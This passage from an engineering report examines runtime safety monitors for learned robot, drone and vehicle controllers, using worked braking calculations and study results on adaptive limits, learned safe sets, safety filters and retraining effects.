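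The difference is even greater for delays. An unexpected delay of 0.2 seconds uses up the late monitor's whole allowance, while the gentle monitor could tolerate 1.37 seconds in total, provided the robot then brakes at the full 1.0 m/s².

Engineers can restore some of this margin without returning to gentle braking. If they double the measurement allowance to 0.4 metres, the late monitor acts at 1.20 metres, still almost a metre later than the gentle one. Without an addition like this, they lose the extra margin hidden in the comfort distance.

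### How often the safety-player has to act

Trapp warns that the counter-player "still needs to be highly-reliable" even though it is outside the safety-critical path. It should be high-quality and follow basic safety principles, but it does not need what Trapp jokingly calls "religious" safety.

The reason is that any safety-player occasionally fails. If situations in which only the safety-player can prevent harm arise at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and it fails with probability $p$ each time, the rate of harm is

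$$\lambda\,p .$$

Suppose the safety-player fails once in 100,000 such situations. If a poor counter-player causes one every hour, a stop will fail about once in 100,000 hours of operation. A fleet of 40 robots working around the clock would then have a failed stop about once every 104 days. If these situations arose once every 100 hours instead, the same fleet would have a failed stop about once every 29 years.

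The number of interventions alone does not give $\lambda$. A conventional monitor makes many needless interventions, and if one of those fails, no collision follows. In the invented example of 1,000 runs, only 18 of the 120 stops prevented a collision. A late monitor makes fewer interventions, but a larger share of them are necessary, so an operator who sees the number of stops halve can't conclude that the risk has halved.

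The counter-player's task is much easier to test than a safety function, which would need the years of fleet driving calculated earlier. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the counter-player causes at most one dangerous situation per 100 hours, engineers need about 300 hours of operation without one. Forty robots can collect that in seven and a half hours, so engineers could repeat the test whenever they retrain the network.

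The multiplication is valid only if the safety-player is no more likely to fail in situations the counter-player causes than in other situations. Dust in one corner of the warehouse might interfere with the counter-player's camera and the safety-player's scanner at the same time. The safety-player would then fail in far more than one in 100,000 of the situations where the robot needed it, and 300 hours of driving on a clean floor would not reveal this.

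## Can the envelope adapt to the situation and still be trusted?

Even a monitor that intervenes late must allow for a wet floor and a person who keeps walking, because it cannot rule out either. If it could rule them out, it might use a wider envelope on a dry floor in a closed aisle and the tight one everywhere else. The limits would then depend on information about the surroundings, and engineers would have to show that this information is reliable.

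### Turning the hazard analysis into a runtime model

Engineers normally finish the worst-case hazard analysis before they release a product. Trapp, Schneider and Weiss (2018), in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management*, proposed a framework in which the finished system contains safety models and evaluates them while it operates. A year later, in a paper presented in Fraunhofer's *Dynamisches Safety-Management für autonome Systeme*, Trapp and Weiss described the aim as considering "the actual case instead of the worst case". According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Adaptive safety and performance management*, highly automated, model-based development makes it possible to move parts of the risk analysis into the running system.

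*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a loop. The robot collects information from its own sensors and possibly from outside sources, such as a camera on the warehouse ceiling. It estimates the risk of its current situation and planned movements, and checks its own capabilities, such as the condition of its brakes and sensors. It then plans the most useful behaviour that keeps the risk acceptable, carries it out and starts again.

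Trapp's *Adaptive Safety Control* (Fraunhofer, 2023), an article on resilience, gives an example of a change in capability. A car drives into a cold, foggy valley, and the sensor that measures how fast the car is turning loses its calibration. The car replaces the sensor's reading with an estimate from other data. The estimate is less accurate, so every function that uses it has to adapt as well.

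These calculations can be fast. *ReSonAte* (2021) reuses the design-time hazard analysis to estimate how hazard rates change with conditions such as weather and traffic. Each calculation takes about 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the monitors that supply the inputs. Deciding what to calculate is harder. Schneider and colleagues consider distance rules like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety insufficient because these rules don't account for how road users interact. They suggest systems that imitate human judgement of risk, for example with Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from related observations. They consider it an open question which risk factors matter and how to combine them into a single border between safe and unsafe.

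Fraunhofer stresses that engineers, not the robot, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and turn that judgement into rules. For the driverless shuttle that gets stuck in a crowd, they could specify two safety concepts. Above 5 kilometres an hour, the shuttle stops as soon as a pedestrian comes too close. From a standstill, it monitors whether people are paying attention, moves slowly into gaps and checks that people make way.

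### From context to a limit

Engineers can calculate a safe speed $v_{\text{safe}}(c)$ for every situation $c$ that they distinguish. While the robot drives, the monitor keeps a list $C$ of the situations it cannot exclude. The highest speed that is safe in all of them is

$$v_{\text{permitted}} = \min_{c \in C} v_{\text{safe}}(c).$$

Fraunhofer applies the same principle to whole safety goals. A car may drop a goal only if it can rule out every situation in which that goal matters.

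The speeds calculated earlier give the following limits for the robot with one metre of clear floor, assuming a deceleration of 2.0 m/s² on a dry floor and 1.0 m/s² on a wet one.

| What the monitor can exclude | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 |
| A wet floor | 0.27 |
| A person walking towards the robot | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.29 |

If the context is unknown, the list contains every situation, and the robot drives at 0.16 metres per second, as it would with a fixed envelope. A detected failure of a context sensor therefore slows the robot but does not endanger anyone. The table also shows which information is worth paying for. A floor sensor alone adds 0.11 metres per second, whereas a locked gate that keeps people out of the aisle adds 0.84.

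A wrong exclusion is more serious. If the monitor mistakes a wet floor for a dry one in the closed aisle, the robot drives at 1.29 metres per second. If the scanner then detects a crate one metre ahead, the robot brakes too weakly to stop and hits it at about 0.65 metres per second.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested an adaptive limit in simulated driving. A learned driving policy has a safety budget for a run of $T$ steps, and every action has a cost that reflects how close the car comes to other vehicles. At step $t$, the monitor permits an action if its estimated cost is no more than

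$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T-t}\; g .$$

$R_t$ is the remaining budget. The factor $g$ is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changes suddenly, so information about traffic can only tighten the limit. If an action costs too much, the monitor replaces it with a safer one. (The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

Across four driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2 per cent without the monitor to 0.7 per cent with it. The study did not compare the monitor with one that had a fixed limit, so the result supports monitoring but provides little evidence about the benefit of adapting. The guarantee also requires an accurate cost estimate and an acceptable replacement action at every step.

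The budget can also loosen the limit. If the car has used none of its budget after 90 of 100 steps, the whole budget is available for the last ten, and the limit on each action can be ten times as high as at the start. This is reasonable for controlling an average over the run, but a picker who meets a warehouse robot at the end of a quiet shift needs as much protection as one who meets it at the beginning.

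### A margin learned from data

Rules of this kind require engineers to list the relevant situations in advance. In *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (July 2026), Hu, Yuan and colleagues instead trained a network to judge how much clearance a path should have. One network proposes 16 short trajectories from colour and depth camera images, and another, the critic, selects the best.

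During training, the critic sets a separate required clearance for every point $j$ on a trajectory:

$$d_{\min,j} = 0.1\text{ m} + \operatorname{softplus}\bigl(q(f_j)\bigr).$$

The input $f_j$ describes the point's surroundings, including the distance to the nearest obstacle, and $q$ is a small network. The softplus function's output is always positive, so the required clearance never falls below 10 centimetres.

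A trajectory loses points wherever it comes closer to an obstacle than the required clearance, or if it approaches the 10-centimetre minimum too quickly, bends sharply or takes a detour. If these were the only penalties, the network could improve the score by reducing the required clearance everywhere. To prevent this, another penalty grows with the squared difference between the required and the actual clearance. This penalty lowers the requirement in narrow passages and raises it in open space. When the researchers removed it, the success rate in one set of simulated buildings fell from 78.3 to 63.3 per cent.

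The penalty works well for choosing between paths, but it would be a poor basis for a safety limit because it ties the margin to the available room. The margin would shrink in a narrow passage, even though narrowness does not make the passage safer.

In the same simulated buildings, NavDP, a planner with a similar trajectory generator but a fixed margin, reached the goal in 71.0 per cent of 300 runs, about seven percentage points below the planner with the learned margin. Hu and colleagues then tested both planners on a Unitree G1 humanoid, with ten runs in each of three places. Both succeeded every time in a wide corridor. In an apartment, the learned-margin planner succeeded ten times and NavDP nine times. In a cluttered laboratory, the learned-margin planner succeeded eight times and NavDP six times. Ten runs in each place are too few to establish a difference of this size.

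The test in narrow passages isolates the effect of the margin better. The researchers measured narrowness as the smallest width the robot can safely pass through, divided by the passage's width. For a robot that needs 0.6 metres, the three passages they tested would be 1.00, 0.80 and 0.67 metres wide.

| Narrowness | Fixed margin of 0.5 m | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Passed | Passed |
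| 0.75 | Stalled | Passed |
| 0.90 | Did not pass | Did not pass |

At 0.75, the fixed-margin planner classified the passage as impassable. The learned critic allowed a smaller clearance there, but at 0.90 it did not reduce the margin any further, and the robot did not go through.

The refusal is encouraging, but it does not prove that the robot always keeps 10 centimetres away from obstacles. The critic calculates clearances from exact distance maps that are available only in simulation. The robot instead uses a second network that learned to predict the critic's scores from camera images and does not calculate distances. The paper describes no separate check of this minimum distance while the robot is driving, so a safety case would need a monitor that measures the distance independently.

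### Learned safe sets

Reachability analysis bases the limit on whether the robot can still avoid a collision, but it is too slow to repeat for every new obstacle. In the October 2026 dissertation, Derajić therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the results of the analysis.

The training data came from 2,500 obstacle maps of a simulated warehouse, each covering six by six metres. Rotated and mirrored copies brought the total to 20,000, and a conventional solver calculated the safe set for each one. During operation, a large network reads the current map once per planning cycle and generates the settings of a much smaller network. The planner can then query the small network many times to check whether particular states are safe. Processing a map takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with one or two seconds for the solver.

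One of the test vehicles drives at a constant speed and can only steer. Its learned and calculated safe sets shared about 94 per cent of the volume that they covered together. The network classified 1.6 per cent of all states as safe when they were unsafe. The solver's grid had 200,000 states, so this is an average of about 3,200 dangerous errors per map.

An error of 1.6 per cent over all states can mean a higher error rate in the monitor's decisions, because errors are most likely near the boundary of the safe set, where the monitor has to decide whether to intervene. A planner that looks for the fastest permitted route may also tend to choose routes through states that the network wrongly permits.

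Derajić gives further reasons why accuracy does not guarantee safety. Tests at selected states guarantee nothing about the states in between, or about conditions missing from the training data. A barrier filter also uses the slope of the safety function, so a wrong slope can produce a wrong correction even when the network has classified the state correctly. The overlap score is weak evidence of how well the network works in new places, because copies of the same map could appear in both the training and the validation data.

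In a planner that looked only half a second ahead, the learned sets raised the success rate by up to 52 percentage points over the best planner with conventional distance constraints. They still had an advantage in a simulated house that was not in the training data.

#### What the structure of the network can guarantee

Derajić's later methods rule out one kind of error by construction. The network no longer predicts the whole safety value. It predicts only a correction $r$, which the monitor subtracts from the present margin $c$ to the obstacles on the map:

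$$\hat V(x) = c(x) - r(x), \qquad r(x) \ge 0 .$$

The predicted value $\hat V$ can never exceed the current margin. A position inside a mapped obstacle has a negative margin, so the network cannot classify it as safe, no matter how badly it was trained.

In the wall example from earlier, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.5 metres to brake and must stay 0.2 metres from the wall. At a distance of 0.6 metres, the margin is 0.4 metres and the correct value is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, so the state is unsafe. If the network underestimates the 0.5-metre correction as 0.35, the predicted value is $+0.05$ and the monitor lets the robot continue. The structure prevents the network from classifying the wall itself as free, but the network can still underestimate the braking distance.

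An upper bound on the network's error would solve this. If engineers knew that the correction was never more than 0.15 metres too small, they could subtract another 0.15 metres from every prediction, though this would shrink the envelope. Derajić leaves certifying such bounds to future work. For robots with more state variables, the error is harder even to measure. The dissertation's last method handles up to 13 variables. No exact solution is available for comparison with that many, so Derajić tests the method by simulating a robot that follows it.

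The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are on the map. Derajić's methods assume that new obstacles appear at the edge of the sensing range, which isn't true of a picker who steps out from behind a rack. The method for moving obstacles learns the safe set for the robot and one obstacle, then combines the results for everyone nearby. The combined set can miss situations where the robot could avoid either one of two pickers alone but not both.

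### A statistical bound on perception

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned component is right may still be able to limit how often it is wrong. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network that detects obstacles and draws a box around each. It uses conformal prediction, which derives an error bound from past errors without assuming how they are distributed.

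The researchers collected rooms in which the true positions of all the obstacles were known. For every room, they calculated how much the boxes had to grow on each side to enclose the real obstacles completely. With $N$ rooms and a permitted failure rate $\epsilon$, the basic method sorts these amounts from smallest to largest and uses number

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil .$$

For 400 rooms and a failure rate of 15 per cent, this is the 341st amount. If a new room comes from the same distribution, enlarging the boxes by that amount is enough with a probability of at least 85 per cent. (Dixit and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold to allow for an unlucky selection of rooms.)

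The calibration enlarged each box by 0.73 metres on each side. A chair half a metre wide therefore becomes an obstacle almost two metres wide, which would block many passages. As the robot views the chair from new positions, it shrinks the blocked area to the overlap of the enlarged boxes. If every enlarged box contains the chair, the overlap does too.

This is valid only if the boxes are enlarged enough for all positions at once, so the calibration uses the worst position in each room, approximated by the worst in a fixed sample. A baseline that averaged over positions enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 metres. In trials with 30 different chair arrangements in a real room of eight by eight metres, a four-legged robot using this baseline hit a chair half the time. With the larger boxes from the worst-position calibration, it remained safe in 90 per cent of trials.

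Using the worst position also makes the bound independent of which planner drives the robot, as Wan and colleagues' theorem requires. The calibrated failure rate would be part of the theorem's term $\Gamma$, the risk of a wrong estimate.

A failure rate of up to 15 per cent of rooms is far too high for protecting people, and reducing it takes a lot of data. To guarantee a failure rate of at most $\epsilon$, the basic method needs at least $1/\epsilon - 1$ calibration rooms, or 9,999 for one failure in 10,000. The guarantee also requires stationary obstacles and new rooms that resemble the calibration rooms. If a warehouse changes its shelving or packaging, engineers may have to calibrate again. Derajić suggests using the same kind of calibration to calculate margins for learned safe sets.

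### Constraints in ordinary language

A robot can learn about some limits only when a person states them. A laser scanner measures the shape of a coffee spill or a taped-off area poorly, if at all. The method in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets a person add such areas by describing them while the robot is driving. A network that links images to words finds the described object in the camera image and draws a box around it. The system then projects the box onto the floor, adds that area to the forbidden zones and updates the reachability calculation.

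In a laboratory test, someone told a small wheeled robot to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape. When the planner didn't have this information, the robot drove through the area and reached the goal in 17.6 seconds. With the language-based filter, the robot went around the tape and took 26.2 seconds. When the planner had the instruction but no filter, the robot collided with an obstacle.

The wording affected the size of the forbidden area. In a simulated home gym, the phrase "floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times as large as the real one, so at least 17 per cent of the real area was missing. "Exercise station" produced an area about four times as large as the real one, which covered most of the room. Santos and colleagues suggest that the calibration method of Dixit and colleagues could make the interpretation more reliable.

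An update to the safe set can also come too late. In one simulation, updating took three seconds, and the robot could not completely avoid the area when the instruction came late. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 4.5 metres in that time, so a spoken warning cannot replace a protective stop.

In this system, language can only add forbidden areas, so a misunderstood instruction can block the robot but cannot remove a wall from the envelope. People also cannot reopen the aisle by telling the robot that the object in it is only packing film.

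### When learning returns to the safety-critical path

Schneider and colleagues point out that judging a situation often requires AI-based perception. This makes the argument for the envelope circular. Engineers separated the envelope from the learned component because they could not certify that component, and now the envelope needs another learned component to set its limits. If an error in this second component can widen the envelope enough to cause harm, the component is safety-critical, even if the design classifies it otherwise.

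We can roughly calculate how reliable the floor sensor must be if we assume that a robot makes 20 hard stops an hour, the floor is wet in one stop out of 100, and every wet stop with the dry-floor limit ends in a collision. For fewer than one collision in a million hours, the sensor must miss fewer than five wet floors in a million. A network that recognises wet floors 99 per cent of the time would miss them 2,000 times too often.

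A common answer is to put a fixed limit beneath the adaptive one. Schneider and colleagues describe designs in which the safety argument relies on a simple last layer, while smarter outer layers should keep that layer from having to act. This resolves the circularity only if the fixed limit is safe enough on its own. At 1.5 metres per second, engineers could always keep the 1.775-metre protective field for a standing person and let a network extend it to as much as 4.655 metres when someone seems likely to walk towards the robot. If the network fails, the robot still has its ordinary protective field, but as calculated earlier it could hit a walking person at about 1.2 metres per second. The network is therefore extra protection if engineers consider the short field sufficient, but safety-critical if they consider the long field necessary, because a wrong prediction would leave the field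 too short.

Assured context sensors avoid the problem for simple questions. A safety-rated switch can detect that a gate is locked, and a load cell can detect that the robot is empty. Engineers can assess these devices with established methods and treat a missing signal as the worst case. Fraunhofer adds that engineers must prove during development which limits are safe in which situations. This approach is the easiest of the available answers to defend, and the locked gate gave most of the benefit in the speed table. This approach does not help the shuttle in the crowd, because no simple switch can detect whether a pedestrian is paying attention.

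Statistical bounds can cover such complicated questions, but their failure rates are currently acceptable only for avoiding objects like chairs, not people. Structural guarantees hold however wrong the network is, but each covers only one kind of error. Derajić's correction cannot remove a mapped obstacle, and Santos and colleagues' system cannot open a forbidden area by misunderstanding a sentence. Neither guarantee would let the monitor treat an object in the aisle as harmless film, because that requires widening the envelope.

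For the film, engineers could use the network to choose between two behaviours that are both safe even if its output is wrong. Normally the robot stops in front of any object. If the network classifies the object as film, the robot crawls forward at 0.1 metres per second with a contact strip on its front that triggers a stop when it touches something. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.0 m/s², the robot would travel another 3.5 centimetres after contact. Engineers would have to show that the strip is soft enough to absorb this movement and that a touch at that speed cannot hurt or trap a leg. They would not have to show that the network can tell film from a leg, because a mistake would lead at worst to a slow touch.

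## How do the learned component and its envelope affect each other?

The network affects how well the envelope works even if it has no influence on the envelope's limits. Its driving determines which situations the monitor must handle, and the monitor filters its commands before they reach the wheels. Engineers can verify the monitor by itself, but the robot's behaviour depends on both parts.

### Plans that the monitor blocks

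Suppose a warehouse robot has to turn out of one aisle into another. The planner chooses a speed of 1.0 metre per second and a turning rate of 1.0 radian per second, and dividing the first by the second gives a curve with a radius of 1.0 metre. The monitor limits the turning rate to 0.5 radians per second so that the load doesn't swing out, but it leaves the speed unchanged, so the radius doubles. By the time the robot has turned 90 degrees, it is a metre further along the old aisle than planned, and probably heading for a rack.

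The engineering firm Motius warns in an article about its mobile robots that if the safety layer limits the turning rate and the planner doesn't account for the limit, the robot may leave its path or fail to turn sharply enough to dock under a trolley. A speed limit missing from the planner can even put the robot on a collision course, because the planned path may require the robot to pass an oncoming obstacle faster than the limit allows.

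The monitor could keep the robot on its curve by halving the speed as well, but the robot would then take twice as long, which matters when anything else is moving. Motius therefore sends the current limits to the planner, which then plans only motions the monitor will permit. As with the alertness value in Trapp's design, this does not weaken the safety argument.

Protective fields that grow with speed cause a similar conflict. With the field lengths calculated earlier, a robot driving at 1.0 metre per second can approach a crate 1.5 metres away without stopping, because its field is only 1.0 metre long. If the planner then speeds the robot up, the scanner switches to the 1.775-metre field, which contains the crate, and the robot stops. Motius avoids this by letting the robot drive faster only after it has switched to a larger set of fields, which it does only when its current warning fields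 are empty. The article gives no test results.

Rejecting a plan without giving a reason can also waste time. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes robots exploring underground in a competition run by a US defence research agency. One planner chose where to explore, and a more cautious one worked out how to get there. The cautious planner correctly rejected a route through a gap, but the exploration planner did not receive the reason and planned through the same gap several times, which slowed the mission. A network can repeat a blocked plan in the same way if its safety monitor sends only a stop signal, although this example involved two planners.

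If the planner keeps a larger margin from obstacles, obstacle avoidance interrupts the robot less often, but some routes are closed off. In *Wavefront Propagation and Fuzzy Based Autonomous Navigation*, a robot followed a path planned only 5 centimetres from the walls, and its obstacle avoidance interrupted it often. A larger planning margin blocked a narrow passage and forced the robot to take a longer route. Tighter limits on motion do not always make a robot safer. In *Probabilistic Trajectory Planning for Static and Interaction-aware Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2023), tighter limits made the robot get stuck and collide more often, presumably because it was less able to get out of the way.

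### Overriding the command or correcting the observation

A monitor can cause trouble even when every command it substitutes looks safe, because the command it replaces may be one step in a longer manoeuvre. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, July 2026) tested this on simulated delivery drones. In each run, about 65 drones flew fixed routes that crossed and merged. Once a second, a learned controller on each drone chose whether to slow down, hold speed or accelerate. Two drones passing within 100 metres counted as a near collision.

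The controller had been trained on accurate satellite positions. In the test, a simulated adversary falsified the positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and the speeds by up to 2 metres per second, so that drones on a collision course seemed further apart than they were. Both protective methods first worked out the most dangerous situation consistent with the false data, in which each pair of drones was closer together than the data showed. One, an action filter, then checked the controller's command against a barrier function for that situation and replaced it if necessary. The other, an observation filter, gave the controller the corrected positions and speeds and left its command unchanged.

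The action filter did not measurably improve safety, but the observation filter cut near collisions by 90 per cent, from an average of about 0.24 per run to about 0.02.

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier condition covers only the next second, while the controller had learned to resolve conflicts over many seconds through a sequence of early speed adjustments. An override partway through can spoil that sequence. At the most cautious setting and with little interference, the action filter overrode nearly every command, yet safety did not improve. Making the filter more sensitive to closing speed, so that it intervened earlier, worsened the results, and at the highest sensitivity they were worse than with no filter.

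The test was unfavourable to action filters, though. Engineers had designed the barrier function by hand and added it after training, and the filter could choose between only three commands. The barrier function also had a weakness that a short calculation reveals. If $d$ is the distance between two drones in metres and $c$ the speed at which the gap closes, the function is

$$h = d^2 - 100^2 - \alpha\,d\,c ,$$

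where $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity to closing speed. With $\alpha = 5$ seconds, one of the values in the study, a drone 162 metres behind a slower one and closing at 20 metres per second still counts as safe. But a drone can reduce its speed by only about 2.6 metres per second each second. Even if it slows as hard as it can, the gap shrinks to about 94 metres unless the drone in front speeds up. The set of states that this filter enforced was therefore not forward invariant, and its poor result says little about filters whose limits include the braking distance.

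The observation filter also has drawbacks. When the satellite signal was accurate, the filter raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run because the controller was responding to dangers that did not exist. Engineers also have to estimate in advance how large the errors can be, and the study assumed that the drones' headings were always right. Most importantly, correcting the observations does not guarantee safety, which still depends on how the learned controller responds. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that an action filter may still be the better choice where a regulator requires proof.

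On a warehouse robot, engineers could give the network positions that place every person 20 centimetres closer than measured, so that the robot slows down earlier, and also keep an independent monitor behind the network. The drone study did not test this combination.

### Training with the filter switched on

A network can also learn what the monitor will do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways of combining a safety filter with training. Engineers can add the filter only after training, run it during training as well, or run it during training and also reward the network for proposals that need no correction. If the filter runs during training, the algorithm must attribute each outcome to the command the robot carried out. Otherwise it would credit a dangerous proposal with the safe result of the correction. The textbook warns that a network trained with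 the filter running may come to rely on it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proved that the filter need not reduce the performance of a single robot trained with it. Experiments show that performance drops when the robot was not trained with the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

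The group added the same filter to four controllers trained without it. The share of games without a safety violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In some situations these controllers kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter kept interrupting them. The best of the four won 53.5 per cent of its games with the filter, compared with 76.5 per cent for a controller trained with the filter from the start. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter cut one controller's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent. The filter was a learned approximation, and even the best controller broke a safety rule in about one game in ten.

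#### A safety layer for a drone in a maze

In November 2026, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, compared training with and without a filter that has a mathematical guarantee. A small network steers a simulated drone through a maze, using 32 laser distances, the drone's velocity and the next waypoint to propose an acceleration $u$. The permitted accelerations form an ellipse,

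$$(u-v)^{\top} M\,(u-v) \le 1 ,$$

with centre $v$ and a shape given by the matrix $M$. Any acceleration inside it keeps the drone within its current cell, a region of positions and velocities that lies in free space.

When the network proposes an acceleration outside the ellipse, the safety layer starts at the ellipse's centre and moves in ten steps towards the nearest permitted acceleration. Every step ends inside the ellipse, so the result is always permitted, even if the calculation stops early. Because the steps are simple arithmetic, the training algorithm can adjust the network using the corrected acceleration as well as the proposed one.

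The network learned by imitating a planner that had a map of the maze. The group then tested it in six unfamiliar narrow mazes, with 108 flights for each combination in the table. Each figure is the number of those flights that reached the goal.

| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer on | Trained without layer, layer off |
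|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

No flight with the layer on touched a wall. Nearly all the other failures were flights that ran out of time. With 10,000 examples, training with the layer raised arrivals from 60 to 102, but with more data the network trained without it did slightly better. The test covered only three training runs, so a gap of six or twelve flights may be chance. The second column is more consistent, because in every row the network trained with the layer had 24 to 36 fewer arrivals when the layer was switched off. This suggests that the network had come to rely on the corrections.

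A correction that looks harmless can stop a robot permanently, as happened in one of the stalls. At a narrow bend, the networks trained with and without the layer proposed similar forward accelerations but different sideways ones. Because the ellipse was tilted, the limit on forward acceleration depended on the sideways acceleration. For the network trained without the layer, the correction removed all the forward acceleration and the drone came to rest. Its laser scan then stayed the same, so the network repeated its proposal and the layer repeated its correction. The network trained with the layer proposed a combination that left enough forward acceleration to get round the bend.

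Even when the network had been trained on the full dataset, the layer corrected about two fifths of all its proposals, most of which were not about to cause a collision. In a separate check, the typical rejected proposal was only about 2 per cent further from the centre of the ellipse than the edge is. The ellipse guarantees clearance by keeping the drone inside a cell that covers only part of the free corridor, and by limiting how fast the drone may approach the cell's edge. A drone that leaves its cell may still have plenty of room. In 72 other mazes, a drone flown without the layer by the network trained on the fewest examples hit a wall in only 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented all the wall contacts, but fewer flights reached the goal.

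The guarantee covers the motion that the drone's model predicts. In a simulated gust, some drones left their cells although every acceleration was permitted.

Engineers can discourage a learned component from relying on its safety filter. In *CBF-RL* (2025), robots trained with a filter and a reward for avoiding its interventions could still navigate round obstacles and climb stairs after the researchers removed the filter. In *Bridging the Gap*, Goldsztejn and Brafman (2024) trained a navigation network before its supervisor, partly so that the network could not learn to exploit the fallback. This matters in a safety case because a network that relies on the monitor creates more situations in which only the monitor can prevent harm.

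### A safer driver in a less safe car

Retraining a network so that it causes fewer dangerous situations does not always make the robot safer if the monitor is left unchanged. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found an example of this in simulated city driving.

A network steered a car by camera, and a conventional monitor used laser measurements to trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and drove each version through 2,400 trips without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed every trip with the monitor, which could brake during the last two seconds before the recorded crash, to measure its coverage, the share of crashes it would have prevented. As in the calculation for Trapp's safety-player, the crash rate with the monitor is the rate without it multiplied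 by the share of crashes it fails to prevent.

The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| Version of the network | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18 per cent more often. The fifth version had stopped making many of the mistakes the monitor could correct, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were of kinds the monitor could not prevent. The monitored car was less safe with the fifth version in all four traffic conditions the researchers tested.

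A fall in coverage is not dangerous in itself. If training removed only mistakes that the monitor would have caught, coverage would fall but the car would crash as often as before. Here the car also had more crashes per kilometre that the monitor failed to prevent, so the later version must have got into some situations that the earlier one had avoided or met less often.

Engineers who had measured the coverage once and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version across the four traffic conditions, but the average in simulation was 0.174.

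The network was very immature, since even its best version crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor. The study also followed only one course of training, and false alarms could not cause accidents in its design. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. The monitor still made every version of the car safer.

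Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a mature controller, but there is later evidence for part of the mechanism. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports on a camera-based runway controller that was retrained on its known failures. The new version failed much less often overall, but the old one did better in some regions. This effect, called catastrophic forgetting, is one way that retraining can create mistakes a monitor has not had to deal with before.

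### What to test again after retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. Wan and colleagues proved a safety bound that holds for any network. Both can be right, because the monitor's coverage is an average over the situations that one network creates and can change whenever the network does, while the bound allows for the worst possible network. If engineers have proved that a robot will cause harm at most once in a million hours, retraining might raise the actual rate from once in 100 million hours to once in 10 million, but not above once in a million.

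The monitor in the driving simulation had no such bound. It prevented between 54 and 76 per cent of crashes, depending on the network and the traffic, and engineers can establish such a figure only by testing. Testing a reliable monitor this way takes far too long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor fails at most once in 100,000 dangerous situations, engineers need about 300,000 such situations without a failure. If the network causes a dangerous situation every 100 hours, 40 robots would have to run continuously for about 86 years, and the test would have to start again after the next retraining. Simulation can supply dangerous situations faster, but only the kinds that somebody has modelled. This is a strong reason to prefer a monitor whose limits engineers can prove.

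After retraining the network, engineers with such a monitor do not have to repeat the proof of its braking rule, but they do have to look for parts of the safety argument that still depend on the old network. For example, the side zones on Nesti and colleagues' rover suit only a slow network, and Yang and colleagues' humanoid filter relies on the recorded errors of one walking controller.

A monitor trained on the network's own behaviour depends on that network even more. Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, froze a navigation network, recorded 50,000 simulated runs and trained a second network to predict when the first was about to collide. When the predicted risk was high, a third network took over until the risk fell. On a small wheeled robot, this reduced collisions from five in 24 runs to one, but the number of runs that exceeded the time limit rose from none to three.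 The risk scores describe what happens if that particular navigation network keeps driving, so engineers who retrain it have to test the risk predictor again and probably retrain the predictor too.

Every change requires a new test of utility, with the monitor switched on, because no safety bound shows whether the robot will get stuck at a bend. The number of interventions is not enough to judge utility. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026, *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*) simulated a vehicle steering between ten obstacles and found that some changes led to more interventions even though the vehicle reached its goal at least as often as before. They recommend combining several measures, such as the share of runs that reach the goal and the reward used in training.

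Stolz and colleagues mainly studied changes to the vehicle. Their monitor calculates the braking distance from the vehicle's mass and braking force. When they weakened the brakes or added mass without updating the monitor, the vehicle collided with obstacles, even though its network had not changed. Updating the two values in the monitor eliminated the collisions in every configuration they tested, without retraining. With weaker brakes, the corrected monitor intervened more often. Retraining the network afterwards usually made little difference, which Stolz and colleagues attribute partly to the simplicity of the simulated vehicle. For a warehouse robot with a proven monitor, worn brakes or a heavier load are therefore a more urgent reason to recheck the envelope than a new version of the network.
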